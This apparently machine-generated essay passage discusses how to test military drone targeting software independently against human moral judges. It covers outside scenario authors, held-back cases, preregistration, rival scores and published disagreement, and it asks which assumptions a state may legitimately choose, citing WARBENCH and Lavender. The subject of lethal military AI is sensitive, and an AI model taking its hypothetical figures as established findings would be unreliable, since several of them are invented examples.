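People who began without the AI made about as many errors once they started using it as those who began with it. Their error rate rose from 7 to 37 per cent. Recording a verdict before seeing the score keeps the score from influencing that verdict, but it may still influence the judge's next one. Testers should keep the scores hidden until the judges have finished every case.

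### Designing an independent test

No single safeguard deals with all these problems, but each of the following closes a particular route.

| Safeguard | What it prevents |
|---|---|
| Outside authors write the scenarios | The test leaves out the same features as the score |
| Judges have never seen or trained with the score | The score influences the verdicts it has to match |
| Testers hold some cases back from the developers | The developers tune the software to the test |
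| The team registers its predictions in advance | The team picks a measure or pass mark that suits its results |
| Testers run rival scores on the same cases | The team's attributes and weights escape comparison with alternatives |
| Testers publish the judges' and experts' disagreements | One group's view passes for a consensus |

Outside authors should know what the drone is for and where it will operate, but not which attributes the score uses, since a list would encourage them to vary only those. They should also have different backgrounds, because authors who all come from the air force that ordered the drone may share its blind spots. A doctor who has evacuated a hospital might ask whether the patients could leave before the strike, and a logistics officer might ask whether the trucks will return tomorrow.

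If developers revise the software after seeing its results on held-back cases, they need new cases to test the revision. To exclude cases that language models had memorised, *WARBENCH* gave models the beginnings of scenarios and discarded any scenario they could continue from memory. It also ran a statistical test for memorisation, but only on open models, because the test requires access to a model's internal probabilities.

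Registration means publishing the plan for the analysis before collecting the data. For the drone, the team might predict at least 90 per cent agreement, with no more than 2 per cent of the strikes it permits being ones that most judges reject. The team should also state which judges it will exclude. *ChatGPT's inconsistent moral advice influences users' judgment* analysed only 767 of its 1,851 participants, because the rest had failed at least one of two questions about the advice they had received. The researchers had registered this rule beforehand; otherwise, readers might have suspected them of choosing a convenient subset.

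Comparing the team's score with rival scores shows whether its attributes and weights improve agreement with the judges. One rival might count only expected deaths. If it matches the judges on 93 per cent of the cases and the team's score matches them on 95 per cent, most of the agreement may come from the death count. Another rival might add whether the strike could wait. It would do no better than the original score on the team's own cases, but on the outsiders' cases it could match the judges 95 per cent of the time, compared with 72.5 per cent for the original. Existing benchmarks could also serve as rivals. For example, Drinkall's measures would leave out patients killed by a strike on the trucks, whereas a proportionality checklist would count them. Testers could start by sending the judges the cases on which two scores disagree, since these are the most likely to expose a questionable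 assumption.

Publishing disagreement means reporting how many judges accepted each strike, broken down by the judges' backgrounds, not just the majority verdict. The people who write a marking scheme should publish their disagreements too. If three lawyers write separate checklists before agreeing on a common one, publishing all four lets readers see what each lawyer gave up. Armed forces may not want to publish cases that would help an enemy predict the drone's behaviour, but they could show those cases to an outside reviewer and publish the totals.

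These safeguards work best together. Outside authors can't help much if the team later drops the cases its software failed, and registration can't help if every case leaves out the same thing. Even all six safeguards would miss an assumption that the outsiders share with the team. If nobody involved thinks to ask whether the patients could leave, no case will vary that detail and no judge will consider it.

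### Assumptions that a state may choose

A developer can reply that some assumptions belong in the software because the state has chosen them. A government may order its drones never to fire within 500 metres of a hospital, even when the law would allow it. If outside judges would permit some of those strikes, their disagreement doesn't show that the software is faulty. The government may have good reasons for the rule, such as keeping the trust of the local population.

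Setting a certainty threshold is a similar choice. Kahn and colleagues say that Israel's use of Lavender, a system that helps identify suspected combatants in Gaza, reflected the confidence levels that commanders accepted, and treat those levels as rules of engagement. Someone has to set such a threshold because engineering cannot determine how many mistaken identifications a state should accept.

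Testers who overlook their own moral assumptions can penalise a legitimate choice. In the N'Djamena scenario, DeepSeek's plan required troops to identify a hostile act before shooting at armed rebels, some of whom were children. *WARBENCH* called this rule "paralyzing" and criticised it for putting exhausted soldiers at risk. The criticism may be right about the tactics, but a government could reasonably decide that its soldiers should accept more risk to avoid shooting children. The criticism therefore depends on a moral judgement about how much risk soldiers should take.

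However, choosing a rule doesn't make it permissible. A state can't authorise its drones to break the law, and even a lawful rule may be morally wrong. The developer should therefore state before the test which assumptions are deliberate policy. Testers can then check that the software follows the policy and separately ask the judges whether the policy is acceptable. If a developer calls an assumption "policy" only after the judges have rejected it, that claim deserves much less weight.

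Someone still has to choose the judges. If an outside body does this, the developers can't pick people who agree with them, but the outside body must also decide whether to invite officers, aid workers, pacifists or people from the country under attack. A panel of officers may accept a risk to patients that a panel of former patients would reject. Testers could convene both panels and publish both results, but if the panels disagree, someone must decide which panel's verdict the software has to satisfy. That is also a moral decision, and neither panel's agreement with the score can settle it.
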